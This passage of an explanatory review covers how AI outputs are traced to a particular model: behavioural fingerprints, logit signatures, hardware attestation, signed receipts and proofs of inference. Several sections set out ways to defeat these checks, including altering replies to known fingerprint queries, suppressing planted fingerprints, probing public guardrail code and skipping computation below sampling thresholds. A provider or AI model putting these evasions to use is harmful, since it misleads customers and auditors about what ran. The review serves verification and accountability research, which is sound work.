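The 95.3% again depends on a closed list. Pasquini and colleagues also built an open version, which turns a set of answers into a list of numbers and looks for the nearest entry in a database. Users can add a new model without retraining the tool. Accuracy was 91% for models used in its training and 81% for models added later. The lower figure is more relevant in practice, because new models appear all the time. A separate check for whether a model was missing from the database was right a little over 82% of the time.

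Whoever runs the application can also interfere with identification if they know the queries. In a simulation where the operator altered the answers to suspicious queries, LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half. A different set of queries restored accuracy to roughly its earlier level, so keeping the queries private seems important.

LLMmap does badly at finding the parent of a modified model, a task it wasn't built for. In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) tested it on 22 models that developers had derived from others, with 19 possible parents to choose from. LLMmap ranked the right parent first in 5 cases. Their own method did so in all 22, but it needs more access to the models. It uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options A, B, C and D in multiple-choice questions, over nearly 13,600 queries per model.

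### Answers one word long

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) needed much less output from each model. The method relies on language models being bad at choosing randomly. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 mostly 53, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57. A uniformly random choice among 100 numbers would have 6.64 bits of entropy. Across all of Bruckner's questions, the median was 1 bit.

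In July 2026, Bruckner put ten such questions to 165 models, asking for numbers, letters, words, colours, animals, cities and coin flips. Each question came in four languages, making 40 combinations, and most models answered each combination 30 times. This took 326,047 requests and cost $34.44.

To compare two models, Bruckner calculated how far apart their answers to each question were and averaged the results. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It takes the entropy of the two sets of answers pooled in equal shares, and subtracts the average entropy of the separate sets:

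JSD = H(pooled) − ½ H(first) − ½ H(second)

The divergence is 0 if the two models give each answer at the same rate, and 1 if they never give the same answer. Suppose one model always answers 42, while another answers 42 half the time and 47 the other half. In the pooled answers, 42 appears 75% of the time and 47 appears 25% of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. The models' separate entropies are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the divergence is 0.81 − 0.5, or 0.31. In Bruckner's data, the divergence was typically 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between the answers of two different models.

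An investigator checking a claimed identity has to choose a cut-off for accepting a match. A stricter cut-off rejects more genuine models, and a more lenient one accepts more impostors. Bruckner reports that the two error rates are equal at 7.3%. The study made 165 genuine comparisons and 27,060 comparisons between different models, so that rate means about 12 wrongful rejections and nearly 2,000 wrongful matches. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, the equal error rate was 10.6%. Either rate is too high to support an accusation, but perhaps acceptable for deciding which services to examine more closely.

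The method was less accurate at identifying a model's family, which it got right for 59.5% of models, against 18.4% by chance. Heavy retraining seems to be one reason. Nvidia derived a Nemotron model from Llama 3.3, but the model's answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. Palmyra X5, which its vendor markets as its own model, was as close to an openly available Qwen model as two samples from the same model usually are to each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical deviation that may have an innocent explanation, not as an accusation of fraud.

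A model can also look different when another provider runs it. When samples came from the same mix of providers, a genuine pair was closer than an impostor pair 97% of the time. When the reference came from a different provider, the figure fell to 88%. The cause could be anything from different software to a substituted model, and the answers alone don't show which.

Bruckner had to exclude models that always reason before answering, because the final word then comes from a different process. The study didn't measure how fingerprints change over months, or whether they still work when the questions are reworded. The investigator also needs a trusted reference copy of the model to run a check.

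### A constraint on the model's probabilities

The signature that Finlayson and colleagues describe comes from the last steps of the calculation that produces each token, not from the model's habits. By that point, the model has condensed the preceding text into a list of numbers, often several thousand, which serve as the coordinates of a point in space. A normalisation step moves the point onto the surface of a sphere. The final layer then stretches, rotates and shifts the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse, and the model converts the result into log-probabilities. Models have different final layers, so they have different ellipses.

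With only two numbers, the sphere would be a circle of radius 1. If the final layer stretched it by 3 in one direction and 2 in the other, every output (x, y) would satisfy

(x/3)² + (y/2)² = 1

The point (1.8, 1.6) fits, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. For a model that stretched the circle by 4 and 1, the sum would be about 2.76 rather than 1, so a checker could rule that model out.

In tests on downloadable models, outputs fitted the ellipse of the model that produced them several orders of magnitude better than they fitted those of other models. The test could even distinguish the finished Olmo 2 model from the last copy its developers saved before it. Classifiers based on writing style are far less precise.

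However, the method requires log-probabilities for thousands of candidate tokens at a single step, as well as the final layer's parameters, which a closed provider would have to share. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues reported that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider whose API gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models through workarounds.

Someone who wanted to fake such outputs without the parameters would, as far as is known, have to work out the ellipse first. An ellipse in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 unknowns, and each output supplies one equation. Llama 3 8B has d = 4,096, so it would take about 8.4 million outputs. Finlayson and colleagues priced the necessary data at OpenAI's rates for September 2025:

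| Model | Cost of the data |
|---|---|
| babbage-002, OpenAI's smallest | About $1,000 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Over $150,000 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo | Over $16 million |

Solving the equations is even harder. The time required grows with the sixth power of d, so doubling d multiplies it by 64. Finlayson and colleagues ran small cases on 64 processors and extrapolated that a 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years, though they warn against taking the extrapolation too literally.

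The signature is called "forgery-resistant" rather than unforgeable because a shortcut can't be ruled out. The difficulty of forging it grows only polynomially with d, which is far weaker than a cryptographic guarantee. Open models lack even this protection, since anyone who downloads the weights has the ellipse. The signature is also easy to remove, because changing the outputs or the parameters breaks the constraint.

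### Planted fingerprints

Rather than depend on natural differences, some owners train a model before release to give a particular answer to a secret prompt. They can later send that prompt to any service they suspect of running a copy, and the expected answer is strong evidence that it is. Liu and colleagues note that some researchers call this a fingerprint and others a watermark. Unlike a text watermark, the mark appears only in response to the secret prompt, so it would not help identify the source of the pharmacy's email.

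Recognising a model by its behaviour is difficult because the person under suspicion controls the model. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten fingerprinting schemes, most of which used planted fingerprints. They found that a hostile provider with the model's weights could often suppress the evidence while keeping the model useful.

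An owner can also build a test from a model's existing behaviour. Wu and colleagues use multiple-choice questions that the owner's model answers unusually and that models derived from it tend to answer the same way. On average over four model families, a derived model scored higher than an unrelated one 98.6% of the time, compared with 79% to 91% for three earlier methods. The owner needs full access to its own model but only text answers from the suspect model. Wu and colleagues assume the suspect model's provider doesn't know the questions in advance.

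Nasery and colleagues recount that in 2024 a model called Llama3-V turned out to be an unacknowledged derivative of another model. Its developers withdrew it after members of the public compared how the two behaved. This case was probably easier than a dispute with a prepared opponent, because nobody had a strong reason to hide the behaviour until the comparison began.

### Is attribution impossible in principle?

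Cebrian and colleagues argue that, in realistic conditions, nobody can reliably trace outputs to a particular model, even with unlimited data. They build on a result from 1967 by E. Mark Gold about learning languages from examples. In their framework, an investigator sees a model's possible outputs one at a time. The outputs may come in any order, with any repetitions, and the only guarantee is that each one eventually turns up. Attribution succeeds if the investigator eventually settles on the right model whatever the order. The answer depends on how many candidates there are and how they differ:

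| Number of candidates | Models differ in what they can write | Models may differ only in how often they write it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Possible | Can be impossible |
| Infinite | Can be impossible | Can be impossible |

If there are infinitely many candidate models, an investigator may never be able to identify the source with certainty. Suppose one model can write texts of any length and, for every length, another model can write only up to that length. However long the observed texts get, some limited model could have written them all, so the investigator can never be sure that the source is the unlimited one. Cebrian and colleagues think that routine fine-tuning creates something like this series of ever narrower models.

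More surprisingly, identification can also fail when the set of candidate models is finite, even if there are only two. Cebrian and colleagues imagine two models that write only strings of the letter x. Both can write a string of any length, but they give the lengths different probabilities. Either model will eventually produce every string, and the order in which the strings are presented can hide how often each one occurs, in which case the investigator cannot tell from the data which model produced them.

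The proof is sound, but it depends heavily on the assumption about order. Cebrian and colleagues concede that an investigator might detect the difference if the samples came at random from the model. This would be easy in their own example, where the probabilities add up to a one-in-two chance that the first model writes a string of odd length and a five-in-six chance that the second does. Out of 100 random outputs, about 50 from the first model would be odd, compared with about 83 from the second. An investigator who used 68 as the cutoff would be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

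Sun and colleagues' results rest on the same kind of difference, since any of their five models could have written "certainly" but some write it more often than others. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) makes this argument mathematically. It describes tests of whether a given model wrote a text and proves that the rates of false positives and false negatives both fall exponentially as the text gets longer, provided that the alternative sources are distinguishable from the model. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) also treats attribution as a question about probabilities, and reports strong results on code with as few as 1,000 samples. Most disputes would offer far less material than that, and the test needs the candidate model's own probabilities.

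The impossibility result is still relevant when somebody selects the evidence. A person who generates fifty answers and keeps the one least like the model's usual style controls the sample, much as Gold's framework allows. The pharmacy has a milder version of this problem because it sees only the one answer the customer chose to produce.

Cebrian and colleagues also make a practical argument about the number of candidates. They count C closed models, O open models and D published datasets, and suppose that a developer could fine-tune each open model on any one of the datasets:

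N = C + O(1 + D)

By 2025 this gave more than 30,000 possible variants, a number that had been doubling about every six months. Most of them have probably never existed, so the figure is a better guide to how many variants an evasive developer could make than to how many suspects an investigator would have to consider.

Their estimates suggest that computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle in a dispute like the pharmacy's, which concerns one short text. Under their optimistic assumptions, the Frontier supercomputer could calculate the probability of a 100,000-token text under every known model in 1.3 seconds. Doing the same for a year's worth of text from American users would take about 200 years. The investigator would have more trouble getting access to the closed models.

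Fingerprints are weakest at distinguishing closely related models, such as variants of the same model. Both theory and experiments show that the more alike two models' probabilities are, the more text it takes to separate them. A provider could also fine-tune an open model privately without publishing the result. An investigator would then have no reference samples from the actual source, and might at best be able to name the open model it was built from.

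## The case for hardware attestation and signed records

Two fine-tuned versions of the same open model may write almost identical answers, but their weights differ, so the weights have different hashes. Supporters of attestation propose that the machine running a model should hash both the model and its reply, then sign the hashes with a key that the operator can't reach. Anyone checking the source can then verify the signature instead of inferring the source from the wording. Watermark and fingerprint tests always give a probability and need enough text to work with, whereas a signature either verifies or fails, even for a reply as short as "take one tablet daily".

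Outsiders can also run the check, because it requires only public keys. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that tools like attestation give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. The talk is about how AI services handle people's data, but the argument also applies to a provider's promise to run a particular model, since that promise is a policy that customers currently have to take on trust.

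### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operator's own system software. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the usual procedure:

1. The chip's maker gives the chip a secret key that outside software can't read, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
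2. The operator loads a program into the TEE. As it loads, the hardware computes a hash of the program, known as the measurement.
3. The program receives a request, produces a reply, and hashes the two together.
4. The TEE puts the measurement and the second hash into an attestation document and signs it.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the measurement and the hash of the request and reply.

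In symbols, the signed document is

σ = Sign(m, d), where m = Hash(program) and d = Hash(request, reply)

The verifier first follows the signature back to a certificate from the company at the root of the system. For Intel's TEEs, that company is Intel. For the Nitro Enclaves that Jin and colleagues used, it is Amazon, so their verifier has to trust a cloud company. Next, the verifier compares m with the measurement of the program that should have run. This requires the program's source code, or a published measurement from someone the verifier trusts. Finally, the verifier hashes their own copies of the request and reply and compares the result with d. Because the program's code is public, anyone can confirm that it hashes the real request and reply.

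An operator could try to reuse an old document signed when the right program was running. To prevent this, the verifier can send a nonce, a fresh random number that the TEE must include in what it signs. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* makes the nonce part of every attestation request.

Large models run on GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, so the evidence has to cover them too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system in which the verifier checks one signed report from an Intel processor and another from an Nvidia GPU. The hardware encrypts the data that passes between the two.

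A journal app from the company sol pbc does these checks on the user's device. The app, described in *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026), asks for signed evidence about the processor, the software that the machine booted and the GPU. It also rejects processor firmware below a minimum version. If any check fails, the app sends nothing. Its expected values are in its open-source code, so the company can't change what the app accepts without visibly releasing a new version.

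NEAR AI (2026), which sells attested access to models, says that in most deployments the company operating the machines also checks the attestation evidence, and the customer has to accept the result. NEAR AI now uses an Intel service to verify its own evidence.

### Binding the model's weights

The measurement covers the program that the operator loads, but a model's weights usually arrive afterwards, as a very large data file. If the program accepts any weights file, its attestation will not show whether the machine ran the advertised model or a cheaper one. The customer would then have no protection against model substitution, even if everything in the attestation were true.

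There are two common ways to close the gap. The measured program can contain the hash of the correct weights and refuse to load any others, or it can hash whatever weights it loads and include the result in the signed data. The program must also prevent or record later changes, because some serving software can replace a model's weights while it is running, and a hash taken at the start would miss the replacement. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) notes that the open-source program SGLang can do this.

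A weight hash is most useful for open models, because anyone can download the model and compute the hash independently. With a closed model, the verifier has only the hash that the provider published. Attestation can then show, for example, that the machine used the same weights that an outside evaluator tested, but the verifier still relies on the provider to say which product name belongs to that hash.

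Attesting an application doesn't identify the model it uses if the weights run elsewhere. Jin and colleagues ran an AI agent (a program that uses a model to plan and carry out tasks) inside a TEE, but the agent got its answers from GPT-5.1 through an outside API. The attested code could establish which API it called and check that the connection was genuine, but not which weights ran at the other end. Similarly, the software firm in the pharmacy case could attest to every line of its own assistant, and the provider could still send its requests to a smaller model.

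### A worked verification

Suppose the provider does run the pharmacy's model in a TEE, and the attestation covers the program, the weights, the request and the reply. The customer asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the reply begins, "No, doctors advise against taking the two together." The customer saves the request, the reply and the attestation document, and later gives all three to an investigator. In the table, a41f and 09c7 are invented, shortened hashes.

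| Check | Saved reply | Reply with the first comma removed |
|---|---|---|
| The signature leads back to the chip's maker | Passes | Passes |
| The measurement matches the published program | Passes | Passes |
| The weight hash matches the advertised model | Passes | Passes |
| The hash of the request and reply matches the signed one | a41f and a41f: passes | a41f and 09c7: fails |

Without the comma, the reply begins, "No doctors advise against taking the two together," which means the opposite. The check detects the change but doesn't show how much of the text has changed, so a copy with one corrected typo fails in the same way as a reply that someone made up.

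An altered reply would pass the check by chance only about once in 10⁷⁷ tries, because the hash function that Jin and colleagues used produces 256 bits. To test whether their system detected tampering, they changed a line of the attested program in 10 trials, a random byte of the document in 100, and the reply in another 100. Verification failed, as it should, in all 210 trials.

If the customer kept the reply but lost the document, the investigator can't tell whether the reply is genuine or the customer typed it. This could happen often, because someone who copies an answer into an email is unlikely to copy the document as well. In the demonstration by Jin and colleagues, the full document was nearly 6,500 characters long, more than three times the length of a typical 300-word answer, and users received it only if they asked. The provider could keep the documents itself, but then the customer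 would depend on the provider to produce them.

### What a valid attestation leaves unproved

Jin and colleagues built their system for developers who claim that their agents use a guardrail, a program that screens a model's inputs or answers. A valid attestation proves that the guardrail ran. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising this as proof of safety, since the guardrail may be wrong. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. A fact-checking guardrail caught 81% of false answers, and 29% of its flags were mistaken. Because the guardrail's code has to be public, a dishonest developer can also study it for ways to get bad answers past it.

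This design kept the developer's agent private, including its hidden instructions. The TEE loaded the agent after taking the measurement, so the attestation didn't identify it. If the pharmacy had told its assistant to play down side effects, a similar attestation would still have passed verification. The chat version of the system also left the user's question out of the signed hash, so a genuine "No, doctors advise against taking the two together" could have been the answer to a question about two other medicines.

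Attestation identifies a program, but the program may have security flaws. Miller reports that in November 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in software NEAR AI was running inside its TEEs. A measurement taken when a program loads doesn't reveal malicious code added later. That same month, a server at Phala, another provider of attested models, was breached while running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, from 2025, and volunteers have done most of the checking since.

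The verifier must also trust the chip, because anyone who extracted its secret key by physical attack could sign false attestations. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* adds that users of such services still have to trust the companies that operate the network and the systems that monitor for abuse.

### Receipts from the provider

A provider can sign its replies without any special hardware. Guan's AEX protocol adds a signed receipt to an ordinary API reply. Guan tested a prototype on a single computer with a simulated provider, and checking a receipt typically took 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds.

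Guan's main concern is the companies that sit between a customer and a model. Guan cites an audit that found 17 unofficial services claiming to offer well-known models. Researchers had used these services in 187 papers, and nearly 46% of the endpoints the auditors tested failed a fingerprint check. A reseller that secretly used a cheaper model couldn't produce a receipt signed by the real provider, so a customer who insisted on one would notice.

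Some changes along the way are legitimate. For example, the pharmacy's software firm might add safety instructions to each question or remove personal details from each answer. Under AEX, a firm that changes a request signs a receipt linking the hash of the version it received to the hash of the version it sent on. Similar receipts cover changes to replies. The customer can then see that a trusted firm changed something, though not necessarily what it changed. AEX also puts the surrounding data into a standard format before hashing it, so reordering the fields doesn't break the check, although changing even a comma in the answer still does.

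Many services send a reply in pieces as the model writes it. AEX links the hashes of these pieces in a chain, which exposes a missing or reordered piece. A customer can also require a receipt, and a service that follows the protocol must then return an error if it can't supply one.

A receipt records only what the signer claims, so it is enough when nobody has reason to suspect the signer. If the pharmacy and its customer disagree about what the assistant said, the model's provider may have no reason to favour either side, and a receipt from the time would largely settle the question. A receipt can also be good evidence against the signer, since a provider can't easily deny sending a reply it signed. But a provider that wanted to pass off a cheaper model could put the advertised model's name on every receipt. A customer who suspects this needs evidence of the computation itself. Guan suggests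 combining the two methods, so that the hardware attests to the program and the program signs the receipts.

### Credentials attached to files

Signed records are already widely used for files. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for Content Credentials, which are signed records of where a file came from and how it has changed. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes how a credential can label a file that an AI system made or modified. The credential can also mark which parts the AI changed. The label is tamper-evident, meaning that checking the signature reveals later alterations.

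OpenAI attaches these credentials to some media files, and Anthropic attaches them to supported files that Claude generates, such as PNG and JPEG images. Anthropic also offers a free public tool that checks files for Claude's credentials. Like the text watermark, a valid credential shows that Claude processed the content but does not establish that Claude was its author.

Text copied out of a file normally loses the file's credential. C2PA's technical specification defines a way to embed a credential in plain text as a run of invisible characters, but this is uncommon and the characters are easy to strip out. The main alternative for pasted text is a separate receipt or attestation document, which the customer has to store with the text.

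### What attested computing costs

Signing adds little delay. In tests by Jin and colleagues, creating an attestation took about 98 milliseconds and verifying it took 5. Guardrail checks and replies took 25% to 38% longer inside the TEE. The server was also about 18 times as expensive per hour as the small one the agent would otherwise have needed, mainly because everything had to fit in protected memory. But that server had no GPU and didn't run the model.

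For GPUs, estimates from 2026 vary considerably:

| Nvidia GPU | Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | Answering requests, carefully configured | 1–3% |
| B200 | Answering requests, standard software | 30–40% |
| B200 | Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| B300 | Answering requests | 13–27% |

The B200 figures come from Asad and Grunseid, and the B300 figure comes from Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*. Both teams work for confidential computing companies, which gives them an interest in low figures, although they publish unflattering ones too. Yin and Wang warn that their main numbers come from single runs.

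Both teams found that the GPU's arithmetic barely slows down. On the B300, large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed. Most of the slowdown occurs when data or commands pass between the processor and the GPU, because each encrypted transfer adds a fixed delay. Asad and Grunseid simulated one step of a model's work, which involved about 181 separate commands to the GPU. With protection on, the step took 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the commands into one, it took only 4% longer.

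Better software can recover much of the lost speed. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of it in one test by changing a single setting, and up to 92% in some busy conditions with a larger change. Without such fixes, a provider that lost 27% of its speed would need about 37% more GPUs to handle the same traffic (1/0.73 = 1.37), compared with about 3% more at a 3% loss. The percentage loss may also be larger on faster chips. The same serving software lost about 10% of its speed on Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300.

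Results on older chips also depend on the workload. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the slowdown on Nvidia's H200 shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once and longer inputs. *OpenPcc* (2026), a prototype on the H100, measured the slowdown from its own checks separately from that caused by the protected hardware. The checks added less than 10% to the GPU's time per request.

### Which chips and services support it

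Intel and AMD make processors with TEEs, and Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services rent out machines that have them. Nvidia's GPU attestation began with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and continued with Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. Its newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, it is the first rack-scale platform to encrypt the links among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors.

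Attesting many chips as one system is harder than attesting a single GPU. A 2026 CC Summit talk on Nvidia's attestation work listed this among the new challenges with Vera Rubin. Yin and Wang found that customers could verify the processor and the GPUs on the B300, but not the software that controls the network between the GPUs.

OpenAI is testing a service that runs models in what it calls "attested confidential environments". *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented the service in September 2026 and began a pilot with a small group of business customers in November. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that the service is still at the alpha stage and has no published price.

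The *Confidential Inference Paper*, by Anthropic and the research group Pattern Labs, describes a design that includes attestation of the running workload. The privacy product that Anthropic announced in September instead stores customers' data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys. This gives customers more control over their data, but it doesn't show them which model answered.

Smaller companies have gone further. Cohere's Model Vault, which gives each customer a separate copy of the service, has used confidential computing since September. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to release the software that runs it so that independent auditors can check it. Phala's *Private Inference* page lists open models that run in TEEs, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest available. Chutes, another provider, marks which of its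 models use TEEs, and its *Private inference* page warns developers not to call evidence verified merely because it has the right format.

These companies mostly sell attestation as a way to keep data private, which may not produce the record an investigator needs. A customer's software can check the machine, open an encrypted connection to it and trust whatever comes back, but the customer can't then prove to anyone else that a particular reply came from that machine. To make that possible, the service must also sign a hash of each reply. Some providers keep public logs of the software they ran, which Miller says auditors can consult later, but these logs don't contain the replies.

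Attested services also handle very little traffic. Miller estimates that providers using TEEs carry at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens a day that pass through OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to many AI providers.

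## The case for cryptographic proofs and recomputation

Hardware attestation requires the customer to trust the company that made the chip. Some researchers also want evidence from the computation itself, but without relying on that trust. A provider could attach a mathematical proof to each reply, or someone else with a copy of the model could rerun the computation and compare the results.

### Objections to the alternatives

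In FlashProve-Next, Song argues that attestation only moves the customer's trust to the chip vendor. The vendor has to protect its root keys, keep its firmware sound, and stop attackers from inferring secrets from side effects such as timing or power use. Attestation also ties the provider to particular GPUs, and Song notes that it doesn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

The best reply is probably that attestation adds little overhead. Song cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 in which protection reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with only one, whereas proofs multiply the computation required many times over. The chip's maker also has little reason to take sides between a pharmacy and its customer.

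Song's objection to signed receipts, that the signer is the party under suspicion, doesn't apply when the dispute is between other people. A cheating provider still takes a risk by signing a false receipt, because the receipt becomes lasting evidence of the lie if an audit or a whistleblower later reveals which model ran.

Song concedes that rerunning the computation works well, but only for a verifier who has the weights, everything the model read, and the random seed (the number from which the software derives its random draws). A customer of a closed model doesn't have the weights or the seed, and rarely sees the hidden instructions. But anyone can download an open model, and a provider could give an auditor access to a closed one.

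### How a proof of inference works

The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. Like a hash, a commitment is short, and the provider can't later find different weights that match it. For each reply, the provider then produces a proof, a file that anyone can check against the commitment, the request and the reply. If the check passes, the committed model produced that reply, except with negligible probability. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests using such proofs to catch routing services that secretly substitute another model, or attackers who tamper with the tokens on their way to the user.

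The prover expresses the steps of the calculation as equations and combines them into claims that certain polynomials are equal. The checker can test these claims without having the weights or repeating the calculation. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so testing a claim at one random point usually exposes an error. Suppose someone claims that (x + 1)² equals x² + 3x + 1. The correct expansion is x² + 2x + 1, so the two sides agree only at x = 0, and testing any other number reveals the mistake.

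Real proofs use much larger polynomials, but also far more possible points. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that draws its points from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. To make a proof zero-knowledge, the prover mixes in random values so that the numbers the checker sees reveal nothing about the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) points out that this doesn't hide the customer's question from the provider.

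The customer still has to know which product the commitment corresponds to, as with a weight hash in an attestation. A dishonest provider could commit to a poor model from the start. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, which showed that a model can have the published size and structure of a large one yet take very little computation to run.

### Why earlier systems proved an integer model

The equations in a proof have to hold exactly, but AI chips use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a limited number of digits. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order depending on which other requests it is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change a token, and Solberg notes that one changed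 token changes every later one.

A proof can include the rounding in floating-point arithmetic, but it takes far longer to produce than a proof of integer arithmetic. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) compared the two on the large matrix multiplications in one of a model's 48 repeated stages, called blocks. For a single token, proving these multiplications would take an estimated 33.87 hours in floating point, while it took 95.46 seconds with integers. Over all 48 blocks, that is about 67 days compared with 76 minutes.

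Earlier systems therefore proved an integer approximation of the model. They used a table of precomputed answers for steps that don't reduce to additions and multiplications, such as the softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. In *NanoZK*, using the table changed the model's perplexity by less than 0.0001.

The full approximation can differ more from the original. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, the integer model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. If the mismatches were independent, the two models would produce the same 20 tokens only about 5% of the time. The integer model may still be nearly as capable, since Solberg found that integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But a provider that serves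 the original model can't use the integer model to prove what the original produced.

Solberg's solution is to serve the integer model to customers. Song would rather leave the provider's normal software alone and prove what it computed. Song also worries about proofs that fail even though the provider is honest. Whether a proof fails may depend on the model's hidden calculations, so a customer who sends enough requests could learn something about those calculations from the pattern of failures. A failure rate of one in a million would leak information after about a million requests.

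### The cost of proving the whole calculation

FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026 with researchers from several universities, generates proofs for an integer version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The model has about 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Solberg reports that, on one H100, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second when it proves 24 passages of 1,024 tokens together, or roughly nine seconds per passage. Each proof is about 18.8 MB.

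Song reports that proving takes 71–93 times the prefill time per GPU, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives 70–95 times. Prefill is the stage in which a model reads existing text, all in one pass. If reading a passage takes a tenth of a second of GPU time, proving it takes seven to nine seconds. Models usually take longer to write than to read, so the multiple would be somewhat lower if measured against the time needed to generate a reply.

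By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely continuation of the passage. That could show which model was running, but not that it wrote the rest of the pharmacy's answer. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard. Solberg adds that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and that a reply someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. That could matter a lot for a medical answer that ends with a warning.

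Sable covers every token, the random draws and where the reply stops. It took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B on one GPU, which Solberg prices at 6.4 cents. Across the models tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The proof for Qwen2.5-32B is about 135 MB and takes 19 seconds to check. It isn't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models for now.

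### Checking random samples of the real computation

FlashProve-Next saves work by proving only a random sample of the calculation. The provider publishes one commitment that covers the weights, the number formats, the hidden instructions and the rule for drawing tokens. While the model answers as usual, extra code records the numbers that pass between its operations. After the reply, the provider commits to this record, and a hash of the commitment and the reply determines which parts to check. The provider therefore can't know the sample before it fixes the record.

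For each sampled operation, the proof calculates the correct result from the inputs the GPU actually used and checks whether the recorded output is within a permitted rounding error. Song derives the permitted error for each kind of operation from published limits on how the hardware rounds. Because every check starts from recorded inputs, small differences don't accumulate as they would if a separate model recomputed the whole reply.

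The samples come from three pools: reading the input, producing the reply, and choosing each token. Without separate pools, a provider could cheat on a short reply to a long prompt without being noticed, because most samples would come from reading the prompt. In Song's example of a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, producing the reply is only about 5% of the total work.

If a fraction f of the work in a pool is wrong, the probability that k random samples all miss it is

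(1 − f)^k

The default is 105 samples per pool, or 315 in all. If half the work is wrong, all 105 samples miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. However, a provider that gets an unlucky sample could change some random value in its commitment and try again in private. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ tries over the life of the service, which raises the probability of at least one success to about

2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

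This is about 1 in 2 trillion. Song's full guarantee, which also allows for other ways in which the proof could fail, is 2⁻⁴⁰.

At the default settings, the guarantee covers only replies in which at least half the work in some pool is wrong. Song accepts that a provider could get just under half of it wrong on every reply and stay within the rules. Sampling still gives some protection below that level, but less as the share of wrong work falls. If 10% of a pool were wrong, 105 samples would all miss it about once in 64,000 tries. That would probably deter a provider with one attempt, but it would not deter one that can retry in private. To give the full guarantee at 10%, Song would need 691 samples per pool, about 6.6 times as many.

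Half is less generous than it sounds, because most ways of saving money make nearly all of the calculation wrong. When Song substituted a smaller model or stored the weights less precisely, 100% of the work counted as wrong. This depends on counting errors carefully. Under an earlier rule, a test provider skipped 38% of the computation, but only 0.01% counted as wrong. Song now also counts an error against later steps that depend on it, which raised the figure for the same shortcut to 98.7%.

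The design still has gaps. Song estimates that one contrived cheat it doesn't cover could avoid about 70% of the work of processing the input while only about 4% counted as wrong. With texts of about 32,000 tokens, a provider that knew exactly which calculations matter least could skip around a third of the computation without exceeding the permitted rounding error.

### Proving times and false rejections

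Song has proved complete replies only from small models:

| Model | Samples | Time to prove | Time to check on a CPU | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 315 | 3,878 s | 12.0 s | 150 MB |
| Qwen3-0.6B, newer prover and larger GPU | 153 | 570 s | 10.8 s | 8 MB |
| Qwen3-4B, newer prover and larger GPU | 6 | 273 s | 7.2 s | 8 MB |

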